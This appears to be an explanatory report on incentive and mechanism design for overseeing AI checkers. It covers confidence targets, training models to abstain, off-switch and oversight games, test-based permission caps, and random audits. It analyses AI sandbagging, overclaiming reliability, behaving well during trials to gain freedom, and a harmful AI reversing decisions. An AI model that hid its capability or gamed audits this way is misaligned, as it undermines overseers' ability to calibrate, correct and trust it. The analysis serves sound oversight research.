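| The AI answers correctly | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| The AI passes the item to a human | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI answers wrongly | −100 | −80 | −4 |

An AI that receives the overseer's payoff therefore makes the same choices as one that receives 1, 0 or −4. The same argument works for any costs, because a human check always costs c + L(1 − h) = L(1 − t).

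For this to work, the developer needs to know the cost of an error, the human's fee and the human's accuracy. The developer could avoid estimating the human's accuracy by penalizing the AI 5 for the fee each time it passes an item to the human, plus 100 if the human gets it wrong. But then the AI has to predict how well the human will do, and somebody has to find out when the human was wrong.

The AI must also gain nothing else from acting alone or from passing an item to a human. This is hard to guarantee. The AI may have a stake in whether the item is accepted, and it may also prefer to leave difficult items to a human because training punished its mistakes heavily.

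### Explicit confidence targets

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models bluff partly because tests reward bluffing. A typical benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

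"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding an explicit confidence target to each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. A target of 0.50 gives a penalty of 1 point, and 0.90 gives 9. (The paper lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

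Without a stated target, a model has no standard for how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the target. An evaluator can test this by comparing accuracy and error rates at several targets, without asking the model for a probability.

If a model followed such targets, an overseer could lower the target from 0.80 to 0.70 when human checkers had a backlog, and the AI would decide more of the items itself. The overseer could also rank the AI's verdicts by running the same items at several targets, since a verdict it gives at a target of 0.90 should be more likely to be correct than one it gives only at 0.60.

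Instructions alone don't seem to make models abstain when they should. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave leading models school-level maths problems and warned them of penalties for wrong answers as high as 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models rarely abstained, and their rate of wrong answers remained high. They may have failed to take the penalty into account, or they may have been highly confident in wrong answers.

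### Training models to pass

Mohamadi, Wang and Li then used rewards of 1, 0 and −λ to train a small Qwen model on logic puzzles. Models trained with larger penalties made fewer errors and were right more often when they answered. But each penalty required its own model, so an overseer who wanted a new threshold would have to train another one.

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one model for all thresholds. They used Kalai and colleagues' instruction with a random threshold for each training question, but the model's refusal rate hardly depended on the threshold.

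*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traced this failure to a detail of the training algorithm. The model attempts each question several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts are wrong and half are passes, which earn 0. With a penalty of 4, the average is −2 and the standard deviation is 2, so the passes score +1 and the wrong answers −1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the scores are again +1 and −1, and the model learns the same thing from this group whatever the target. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and passes, which the paper found to be rare.

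To fix this, they stopped dividing by the standard deviation. They also gradually shrank all the rewards at high targets, because the large penalties there could otherwise dominate training. All three rewards for a given target shrank by the same factor, so answering still had the higher expected reward only when p exceeded the target.

As the target rose from 0.10 to 0.90, the share of questions the resulting four-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged across eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 0.90 target. On competition maths, its behaviour changed smoothly between targets one percentage point apart, and wrong answers fell much faster than right ones.

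He and colleagues also compared a 30-billion-parameter version with a model trained to state its confidence. They used an outside threshold to decide which of the second model's answers to keep. When the two models answered the same share of questions, they made similar numbers of errors. Letting the AI choose therefore doesn't seem to make it much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It did allow finer control, because the other model stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points.

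Another method needs no graded answers because it uses the probability a model already assigns to its own answers. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes training models to say "I'm not sure" on questions where that probability was low. But without graded answers, the developer cannot tell whether the cut-off for "low" corresponds to 80% accuracy or 50%.

In all of these experiments, a model passed by declining to answer, and nobody took over the question. The results show that models can learn to pass, but the experiments didn't test whether passing leads to better final verdicts.

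### The off-switch game

Whether passing a decision to a human helps depends on what the human does next. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on whether an AI would let people switch it off, gives a simple model of this. A robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow or block it. The robot wants what is best for the human but, unlike the human, isn't sure how much the action is worth to them.

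Let U be the action's value to the human, where doing nothing has value 0. Acting immediately is worth E[U] on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than E[U] or 0, and it is strictly greater than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose a change to a program is worth 10 if it works and −50 if it breaks something, and the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of working. Making the change immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Waiting for a human who can always tell whether it works is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

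If the human makes the right decision only 85% of the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.85 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 50 = 6.9, which is still better than the 4 from acting. But if the AI thinks the change has a 99% chance of working, it values acting at 9.4 and waiting at about 8.3, so it goes ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because it knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler would make poor decisions.

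They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action of value U, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot thinks is best. Waiting is therefore more attractive when the robot is uncertain and the human is discerning. It is less attractive when the robot expects the human to overrule a choice it thinks is clearly right. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

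The original game gives the human all the relevant information, while in checking work the AI has some of it. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each party its own private information. In their main example, an AI has code for deleting files and knows whether it is legacy or modern code. Only the human knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

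| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code, for an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the AI should sometimes act without waiting here, even though both want the same thing and the human is rational.

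In this arrangement, a human who knows the AI's policy can also infer from its waiting that the code is modern. Human checkers could similarly use the knowledge that an AI passed an item to them, and of what kinds of doubt lead it to do so.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make all the decisions without any loss. An AI should therefore keep even a doubtful item if the human has nothing to add. They also found cases where giving the human more information makes it best for the AI to wait for the human less often, so the number of items an AI passes to the human is a poor measure of how well it cooperates with people. Both versions of the game treat human attention as free, so they leave out the running example's fee, which makes passing an item worthwhile in fewer cases.

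### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds penalties for asking and checking, and lets the game continue over many steps. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The AI chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change or stop the action only if the AI asks and the human oversees.

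They give a condition under which more autonomy for the AI doesn't hurt the human. It has two parts. First, a single quantity, called the potential, must track both parties' incentives, so that whenever either party changes its own behaviour, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential does. Second, the human must not get any separate benefit from being asked, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption. If the AI then switches from asking to playing at some step,

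change in human's payoff = change in AI's payoff + change in human's separate benefit.

If the AI gains from the switch, the first term on the right is positive. The second term cannot be negative under the ask-burden assumption, so the switch cannot make the human worse off.

The easiest way to meet both parts is to give the AI and the human identical payoffs, as in the table of the overseer's costs. The theorem is then almost obvious, because anything that benefits the AI benefits the human equally. The theorem is more useful as a list of things that can go wrong. For example, human checks show the overseer how reliable the AI is, so the overseer may benefit from being asked. An AI that saved money by asking less often could leave the overseer worse off.

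Small differences in rewards can also matter. Overman and Bayati show that if each party's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, a switch to playing that benefits the AI lowers the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the one before. For separate items with no later consequences, γ is 0, so a κ of 0.01 limits the loss to 0.04. In a long task with γ = 0.99, the limit for the same κ is 4.

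Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played the game, one as the AI and the other as the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Both received the same reward, which penalised unsafe actions and unnecessary checks. After training, the AI asked its partner at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. This shows that two models can learn to coordinate. It doesn't show that people would catch the AI's mistakes, because the simulation guaranteed a safe step whenever the AI asked and its partner checked.

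### When the AI is sincerely overconfident

The right payoff doesn't help if the AI is wrong about its own reliability. If it believes it is 85% reliable on the hard items, it expects to average 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 per answer. It actually averages −1, and the overseer pays 9,600, the same amount as if the AI had deliberately overclaimed.

Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment showed the same problem. The models chose sensibly given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept about half, which was the right share, but it was no better at telling good contracts from bad ones. Similarly, an AI checker that learned only to hand over more cases would add human checks without getting better at choosing which cases need them.

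As with stated confidence, the overseer can correct for known overconfidence. Here, that means setting a higher target, which works as long as the AI still believes it is less reliable on the hard items than on the easy ones.

Training with the penalty, rather than just stating it, could correct the AI's estimates of how likely it is to be right, because the AI loses points wherever it is often wrong. But the correction may not carry over to all kinds of question. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, He and colleagues' smaller model was right less than 5% of the time when it had to answer everything. With accurate estimates, it would have left nearly all the questions unanswered when the accuracy target was high. Instead, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, almost the same as the 39 points for a model without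 this training.

### Asking too often, or asking the wrong person

A very large penalty for mistakes, which a developer might set to make the AI safe, can make it pass every item to a human. With a penalty of 100, answering even an easy item has an expected value of 0.98 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02, so the AI passes all 1,000 items, at a total cost of 20,000. If the penalty is left unchanged, a bonus for passing has the same effect once it exceeds 0.90, the expected value of answering an easy item. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn that an underconfident robot will be ineffective, while an overconfident one will be hard to correct.

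An overseer can detect excessive requests for help more easily than overconfidence, because people see every item the AI hands to them. The overseer can have the AI submit a tentative verdict with each of these items, without showing it to the human checker. If the tentative verdicts are right on 98% of the items, the AI is asking for help too often.

The AI may also judge its own reliability correctly and still pass items to a human who does worse. Suppose the human is right on only 55% of the hard items. Each check costs 5 + 45 = 50, while the AI's verdict would cost 40. The reward of 1, 0 or −4 still leads the AI to pass all 200 hard items, which raises the total cost from 9,600 to 11,600. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in practice. The correct threshold for these items would be 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50, which corresponds to a penalty of 1. An AI that bore the cost of the human's mistakes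 would keep the items, but only if it knew that the human was worse at them.

A less capable human can still help if they notice something the AI misses. Overman and Bayati also tested their game in a simulated grid, where an AI had learned an efficient route before the researchers added lava to it. The simulated human didn't know where the goal was and could only choose a random move that avoided the lava. The pair still learned to reach the goal without entering the lava, with the AI asking for help on about 28% of steps. A human who can't tell whether a change to a program is correct may likewise know something the AI doesn't, such as that the program handles payroll and payday is tomorrow.

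## When a capable AI can pretend to be less capable

So far, the main danger has been an AI that claims to be more reliable than it is. Some arrangements instead reward an AI for seeming less capable than it is. An overseer will usually test an AI checker before using it, and use the results to decide how much it may do without a human check. If high scores led to closer supervision, an AI that gained from working alone would do better to sandbag, or hide its ability. Researchers have found that language models sometimes deliberately underperform on tests.

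Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study how an overseer should set an AI's permissions when the AI can influence its own test results. They describe two ways an AI could come to do this. It might recognise a test and work out how its score will affect what happens to it later. Selection could also produce the behaviour without this reasoning. If developers retrain a model whenever they detect misconduct, the misconduct that remains is the kind their tests miss.

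### What a test can prove

An AI can state 98% confidence on any item, so the statement proves nothing. A perfect score on twenty true-or-false items is strong evidence of ability, provided the answers were not in the AI's training data, because an AI that could only guess would get that score about once in a million attempts. A low score is much weaker evidence of inability, because an AI that knows all twenty answers can deliberately get ten wrong. Bergemann and colleagues compare capabilities to certificates that an AI can withhold but not forge.

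In the general model, one AI can pose as another if it can do everything the other can and has information at least as precise. A checker that is good at both medicine and programming can therefore pose as one that is good only at medicine. An AI that specializes in medicine and one that specializes in programming cannot pose as each other.

An AI can't prove its alignment the way it can prove its capability, because an AI that shares the overseer's aims and one that doesn't may behave identically in a test. In an example where AIs differ only in their aims, Bergemann and colleagues assume that any of them can pose as any other.

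The idea of one-sided proof is much older than language models. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied agents who cannot tell certain lies because the messages available to them depend on the truth. They asked when the "revelation principle" still holds. Under this principle, any outcome that an arrangement achieves when agents lie or hide things can also be achieved by one that makes honesty their best choice, so the designer can ignore all other arrangements.

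The principle can fail if some lies are impossible. Suppose a strong AI can pose as a medium one and a medium AI can pose as a weak one, but the strong AI cannot pose as the weak one. An overseer could offer extra freedom to any AI that appears weak, which the medium AI could get but the strong one could not. If the overseer instead gave the medium AI the same freedom for an honest report, the strong AI could get it too by posing as medium. Capability tests avoid this problem because an AI that can deliberately lower its score to the medium level can also lower it to the weak level. Bergemann and colleagues therefore only have to consider arrangements under which the AI does best by performing honestly.

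The AI goes on to act after the test, though, so honest performance isn't enough. The arrangement must also deter the AI from underperforming in the test and later using its hidden ability in a way the overseer didn't want.

### Limits on what the AI may do

A shop owner might let a salesperson offer discounts of up to 15%. The salesperson knows which customers would leave without a discount, but also likes discounts because they make selling easier. The limit lets the owner benefit from this knowledge while preventing the largest unnecessary discounts. Economists call this delegation. Standard references include Bengt Holmström's 1984 work on giving decisions to agents who have private information.

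An overseer can similarly limit how much of the checking an AI does alone. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) distinguishes an AI's capability (what it can do) from its authorization (what the overseer permits). An overseer who doesn't know an AI's capability can still control its authorization, for example by sending every item above a quota to a human.

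Bergemann and colleagues' model of sandbagging covers actions in general, but it applies easily to checking work. Let a be the share of a batch that the AI decides without a human check, and θ the share that it should decide this way. In the running example, θ is 0.80 because 800 of the 1,000 items are easy. Suppose that θ varies from batch to batch and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI can see θ but the overseer cannot.

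The human's loss is (a − θ)². If a is too low, people waste time on easy items, and if it is too high, the AI makes mistakes that people would have caught. The AI's loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is its bias. An AI with a bias of 0.10 would keep 900 of the 1,000 items in the running example, including 100 hard ones.

The AI's capability, c, is the largest share it is able to handle, and the overseer sets a cap, ā, on the share it may handle. The AI therefore chooses

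a = min{θ + b, c, ā}.

The AI's bias is never negative in this model, so the AI never favors doing less than it should. An AI that had learned to avoid responsibility might pretend to be less capable to get less work, and a cap would not help with that.

### The best cap for a known AI

Suppose first that the overseer knows both c and b. The cap affects the AI's choice only when θ is above ā − b. In those batches the AI always does the share ā, so the overseer wants ā to equal the average θ among them. Since θ is spread evenly between ā − b and 1 in those batches, this means

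ā = (1 + ā − b)/2, or ā = 1 − b.

The more biased the AI is, the tighter the cap should be. If the AI cannot handle a share as large as 1 − b, a cap there makes no difference, and the overseer may as well set it at c. With b(c) as the bias of an AI with capability c, the full-information cap is therefore

min{c, 1 − b(c)}.

The table shows this cap for two of Bergemann and colleagues' examples. Bias rises with capability in one (b(c) = 0.4c − 0.1) and falls in the other (b(c) = 0.5 − 0.4c).

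| Capability | Bias, if rising | Best cap | Bias, if falling | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

### Why the cap must not fall as scores rise

Suppose the overseer knows how bias varies with capability but has to learn each AI's capability from a test. If bias rises with capability and the overseer applies the best caps in the table, an AI with capability 1 gets a cap of 0.70 when it performs honestly and a cap of 0.75 when it performs like an AI with capability 0.75. Sandbagging reduces the AI's expected loss by 23%, from 0.072 to 0.055, and raises the human's by about 1%.

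The same thing happens whenever a lower score earns a looser cap, because a more capable AI can always get the lower score. If the cap never falls as the score rises, sandbagging can't give the AI more freedom. The overseer can therefore use only caps of this kind.

It also helps to cap every AI at the capability it has demonstrated. A cap of 0.60 doesn't restrict an AI whose capability is 0.60, but a stronger AI pretending to be at that level loses the use of its extra capability. In practice, this means not letting an AI do unchecked work that it hasn't shown it can do.

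When more capable AIs are less biased, the best cap for a known AI never falls as capability rises. The overseer can then use that cap and do as well by testing as with full knowledge. Less capable AIs would like the looser caps, but they can't pass the tests required to get them.

When bias rises with capability, testing does no better than giving every AI the same cap. The overseer would like to restrict the strongest AIs more than slightly weaker ones, but can do so only by restricting the weaker ones just as much. The best compromise is a single cap that satisfies

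(1 − ā)² = average of b² among AIs with capability above ā.

This is the rule ā = 1 − b with an average in place of the known bias. The average leaves out AIs with capability below ā because the cap doesn't affect them. If capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.50 and 1, the common cap in the rising example is about 0.749.

That common cap works nearly as well as knowing each AI's capability. The human's average loss would be 0.0396 with no cap, 0.0371 with the common cap, and 0.0370 if the overseer knew each AI's capability. With the table's falling bias, testing would also reduce the human's loss by less than 1% compared with a common cap. Testing helps more when alignment varies more sharply. Suppose half of AIs have a capability of 0.90 and a bias of 0.40, while the other half have a capability of 1 and no bias. Testing would then reduce the average loss by about 14% compared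 with the best common cap.

Bias might also rise and then fall with capability, so that moderately capable AIs are the most biased. Bergemann and colleagues show that the overseer should then set one cap for a range of AIs in the middle and looser caps for the most capable. Testing helps because the most capable AIs can prove that they don't belong to the middle group.

Whether an overseer has to worry about sandbagging thus depends on whether its rule gives a more reliable AI more unchecked work or less. The approval rule in the running example gives it more, so an AI that wants its verdicts accepted has no reason to appear worse than it is. But an overseer that becomes more suspicious as the AI becomes more capable gives the AI a reason to hide its ability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published policies that tie the safeguards an AI system needs to its test results. If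 a high score brought only restrictions, the theoretical model would imply that the developer should restrict low-scoring systems too, unless it had other evidence that they weren't hiding their ability.

### Delegating without knowing the AI's aims

Testing works in this model because an AI's capability is evidence about whether it is aligned. But nobody knows whether more capable AIs are generally more or less aligned, and two equally capable AIs may have different aims. An overseer may therefore have to delegate without a test that separates aligned AIs from misaligned ones.

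Uncertainty about an AI's bias raises the human's expected loss, even if the average bias stays the same. If the AI can take any action and there is no cap, the expected loss is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. A known bias of 0.20 gives a loss of 0.04, while a bias that is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.30 gives 0.05. If the AI's capability is 1, the best cap is 0.80 in the first case and about 0.78 in the second. With these caps, the human's loss is 13% higher in the second case. Bergemann and colleagues use this kind of comparison to value interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model and so might narrow the range of biases it could have.

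In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) assume much less about the AI. It either wants to help its user or wants to do as much harm as possible, and the user cannot tell which. In their example, a doctor knows that a treatment will help 40% of patients and harm the rest. The doctor gains 1 for each patient the treatment helps, loses 1 for each it harms, and gets 0 for not treating. The AI sees an attribute that divides the patients into two groups, one with 40% of them and the other with 60%, and reports how many in each group need treatment.

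At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so the average payoff is 0.40. At worst, the smaller group still contains exactly those patients, but the AI claims that nobody in it needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This claim matches the known average, since two thirds of 60% is 40%. The doctor then treats the whole larger group, none of whom benefit, for an average payoff of −0.60. Checking the AI's claims against the known average therefore doesn't prevent the AI from reversing the right decisions.

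The doctor can reduce the harm by limiting how many patients the AI can influence. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees an attribute that separates 1% of all patients from the other 99%. The AI cannot claim that most of the other 99% need treatment, because that would contradict the 25% total, so it can cause harm only in the 1%. If 50% of patients needed treatment, the AI could plausibly make a false claim about either group, and the same attribute would be far more dangerous.

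Fudenberg and Liang's 2026 revision of *Friend or Foe* adds a second safeguard, in which the doctor sets the share of patients to treat and the AI only chooses which ones. An overseer of checking work could likewise set how many verdicts to accept in each category. The overseer could easily verify that number without knowing whether any of the verdicts are right.

In the revised example, the treatment helps 4/9 of patients. The doctor judges each arrangement by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, with a weight of 3/8 on the best and 5/8 on the worst. If the AI has unlimited information and chooses 4/9 of patients to treat, the payoff is 4/9 at best and −4/9 at worst. The weighted average is −1/9, so the doctor would do better to treat nobody.

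The doctor can do better still by restricting the AI's information. It may identify patients who will certainly benefit, but no group in which the chance of benefiting is below 1/3. The best treatment rate is then 1/6. A helpful AI chooses only patients who benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. The most harmful choice is a group in which a third benefit and two thirds don't, for a payoff of −1/18. The weighted average is now

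5/8 × (−1/18) + 3/8 × 1/6 = 1/36.

This is better than treating nobody because the restriction reduces the possible harm much more than the possible benefit. Without the restriction, every gain from a helpful AI would come with an equal possible loss from a harmful one.

Fudenberg and Liang also show where to rely on the AI first. The AI's advice is worth the most where the success rate is closest to 50%. If three age groups have success rates of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10, a doctor who becomes more cautious should stop relying on the AI for the 1/10 group first, then the 7/10 group and finally the 4/9 group.

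These safeguards work even if the AI is as harmful as possible, but they require a lot of control over what it knows. A hospital can withhold a column of data from a prediction program, but an AI checker has to read the item it is checking, and a language model might infer withheld facts from the rest of the text. The weight on the worst case also measures caution, not the probability that the AI is harmful, so the theory doesn't determine what weight the overseer should choose.

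### Is a misaligned AI good enough for the job?

An overseer who can assign probabilities to an AI's possible aims can compare the expected results of delegating and not delegating. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using the AI's accuracy, its alignment and the options available to it (its "reach").

In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability, or leave it closed for 0. Always opening it is worth 2 on average. Before deciding, Bob can rule out one amount that isn't in the box. If he had the same aims as Alice, letting him decide would be worth 2.33 to her. But he values whatever is in the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens it when she would want it left closed, or the reverse. His extra information adds 0.33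 and his misalignment subtracts 0.42, so letting him decide is worth only 1.92 and Alice should decide for herself.

Greater reach can instead favor delegation. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Bob can also open two valuable boxes that Alice can't. The average payoff is 0.67 if Alice acts and 1.90 if Bob does, so she could pay him a substantial fee and still do better than by acting herself. An AI checker that reads languages the human checkers don't know has a similar advantage. But greater reach can also make delegation worse if the extra options include very harmful ones.

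Herrmann and colleagues show that delegating every possible decision to an AI requires much closer alignment than delegating one kind, which can make sense even when the AI is substantially misaligned. To delegate them all, an overseer who knew the AI's beliefs and values would have to agree with it about every choice between two options. An overseer might therefore let an AI check citations on its own but not let it decide which of its verdicts people should audit.

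This approach can use evidence about alignment that Fudenberg and Liang's ignores, but its answer is only as reliable as the overseer's probabilities. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that an overseer could learn by trying delegation repeatedly and comparing the results, though they warn that this is less suitable when mistakes are very harmful. Such trials are also less reliable if the AI behaves well during them because it expects more freedom afterwards.

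### Do AI systems have stable preferences?

In all of these models, the AI has fixed aims, which may describe a language model poorly. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may have preferences that depend on context or go in circles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). They treat the assumption of rationality as a benchmark, and argue that if delegation is difficult even with a rational and transparent AI, it will be harder with an opaque one.

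Bergemann and colleagues offer a weaker interpretation in which "preferences" are just a compact description of consistent choices. They cite evidence that models' choices become more consistent as the models get larger, and say their results should be read as conditional on the instructions the AI receives. This interpretation makes the assumption more plausible but the results less general. An overseer who estimated an AI's bias under one set of instructions would need to estimate it again after changing the instructions.

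The warning against rewarding low scores doesn't require all of the theory's assumptions, because training could produce sandbagging, as it could overclaiming, even in a model with no stable aims. The exact cap of 0.749 depends much more on those assumptions, which include a squared loss and a bias that the overseer can predict from capability.

### Can one number describe capability?

One AI may be better than another at checking medical claims but worse at finding software faults. The general version of Bergemann and colleagues' model allows for this. It helps the overseer that two such specialists cannot pose as each other, which leaves fewer ways to sandbag. But the overseer can no longer rank the AIs by capability and let the cap rise with rank. If the sets of possible AIs and actions are finite, a computer can quickly check whether a proposed policy gives every AI a reason to be honest.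 Finding the best policy is harder, and no method is fast in general.

Tests of separate skills can also miss what the AI can do by combining them. The AI might score modestly on writing code and on searching records, but be able to combine the two skills to do something neither test covered. The overseer would underestimate the AI's capability even if the AI had tried its best on both tests.

### Can the overseer keep its promises?

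Bergemann and colleagues assume that the overseer announces the caps before the test and keeps to them afterwards. Keeping to them is easy when bias falls with capability, because the overseer would choose the same cap anyway after seeing the score.

The problem is harder when bias rises with capability. Suppose the overseer promises every AI a cap of 0.749, and one then demonstrates a capability of 1. The overseer would prefer a cap of 0.70 for that AI. An AI that expected the overseer to break the promise would have reason to hide its ability. The overseer could remove the temptation to break it by not testing, since test results don't improve the cap in this case. But developers also test models to find out how they could be misused, and would find it hard to ignore an alarming result.

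A permanent cap based on a single test is unrealistic too, because the overseer keeps learning from the AI's work. Tian extends the analysis to repeated interactions, where an AI's behaviour now affects its later permissions. The overseer can then use future permissions as a reward, which gives an AI that benefits from more freedom later a reason to do good work now. But if showing its full ability would lead to tighter limits, the AI also has a reason to keep hiding that ability while it works.

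An AI has less reason to sandbag if it cannot tell when the overseer is testing it. In *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen study tests that the AI cannot distinguish from real tasks. An AI that underperformed on every task that might be a test would also underperform in its real work, and so give up much of what it could gain from a looser cap.

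## Testing the AI's reports with random audits and other AI systems

An overseer can also test the AI during its ordinary work by having people check some of the verdicts that would otherwise be accepted. If the overseer picks these items at random after the AI has given its verdicts, the AI cannot choose to report honestly only on the audited items. The overseer can also compare the AI's reports with those of other AI systems on the same items.

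### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the AI gains G from misreporting its reliability. The overseer audits with probability q, an audit exposes the misreport with probability d, and the AI then pays a penalty F. Misreporting does not pay when

q × d × F ≥ G.

In the running example, an AI might claim 98% confidence on a hard item so that no human checks it. If an audit always finds the right answer and the overseer penalizes wrong verdicts, d is 0.40, because the AI is wrong on 40% of the hard items. The penalty must then be at least 50 times the gain with 5% of items audited, or 10 times with 25% audited.

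The penalty also falls on honest reports, since the AI gets 2% of the easy items wrong. This lowers the AI's reward only slightly if audits are accurate. But suppose the items are true-or-false and the auditor is the running example's human checker, who is right 85% of the time. If the human's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the human will disagree with 16.4% of the AI's verdicts on easy items, and most of those verdicts will be correct. A penalty large enough to deter overclaiming on hard items would then take away 38% of what the AI gains when the overseer accepts an honestly reported verdict on an easy item. Audits should therefore be done more carefully than ordinary checks. For example, a majority vote of three such checkers would be right 94% of the time if they made mistakes independently.

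### Costly verification

Economists have studied audits like these since Robert Townsend's 1979 work on costly verification. In his model, only the borrower sees how much a project has earned, but the lender can pay to find out. If the lender cannot audit at random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower repays a fixed amount without being audited. If the borrower reports earning too little to repay it, the lender audits and takes whatever the project earned. The lender audits low reports because borrowers gain by understating their earnings. By the same reasoning, an overseer should audit high reports if the AI gains by overstating its reliability.

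Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman's 2014 work on allocation with costly verification covers a case without payments. A dean has one new post, every department wants it, and only each department knows how valuable the post would be there. The dean does best by naming a favoured department and a threshold. If no other department claims a value above the threshold (after subtracting the cost of checking), the favoured one gets the post unchecked. Otherwise, the dean checks the highest claim and awards the post to that department if the claim is true. The dean therefore checks only when a claim could change the default decision. By the same reasoning, an overseer who normally sends items to people should mainly verify the AI's claims of high reliability.

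### Auditing claims of competence

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies a problem closer to the overseer's. Students take an exam at home and report their own scores, from 0 to 1, and the teacher can make some of them retake it under supervision. The teacher wants grades to match true scores with as few retakes as possible. The teacher's policy must make honesty each student's best choice whatever the others do, and must never give an honest student a grade below their true score.

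Their solution uses a cutoff γ and a maximum penalty ξ. Anyone who reports γ or less gets a grade of γ without an audit. The teacher audits a higher report r with probability

q = (r − γ)/(r + ξ).

The student's grade is r unless an audit contradicts the report, in which case it is −ξ. A student who falsely reports r therefore expects

(1 − q)r − qξ = r − q(r + ξ) = γ,

which honest students get at least anyway. With a cutoff of 0.60 and no grades below zero, the teacher audits 25% of students who report 0.80 and 39% of those who report 0.98. If the teacher can give a grade of −1, these rates fall to 11% and 19%.

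However, students below the cutoff get better grades than they deserve. Meir and colleagues prove that no arrangement that meets their requirements offers a better trade-off between this error and the number of audits. If scores were distributed like those on the SAT, an American college admissions test, auditing 20% of students would keep the average error below 5% of the grade.

The proof assumes that an audit reveals a student's exact competence. An audit of one AI verdict reveals only whether that verdict was right. For such noisy audits, Meir and colleagues offer a different scheme. The overseer audits with a probability equal to the AI's stated confidence r. An unaudited verdict earns r + 1/4, while an audited one earns 1.25 if it is right and −0.75 if it is wrong. With reliability p, the AI expects

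(1 − r)(r + 1/4) + r(2p − 3/4) = 1/4 + p² − (r − p)²,

so honesty is best, as under the Brier score.

This scheme would be too expensive in the running example. An honest AI would trigger 904 audits per 1,000 items, at a cost of 4,520, but knowing the AI's reliability could save at most 4,000. The overseer can audit less often by raising the penalty, but auditing a twentieth as often, about 45 items, requires raising the maximum penalty from 0.75 to about 400. A developer can impose that penalty in training, where rewards are just numbers. But if the AI's only reward is freedom to work unchecked, the overseer cannot push that reward below zero. Meir and colleagues conjecture that the overseer then has no better option than some mixture of auditing everyone and giving everyone the top grade.

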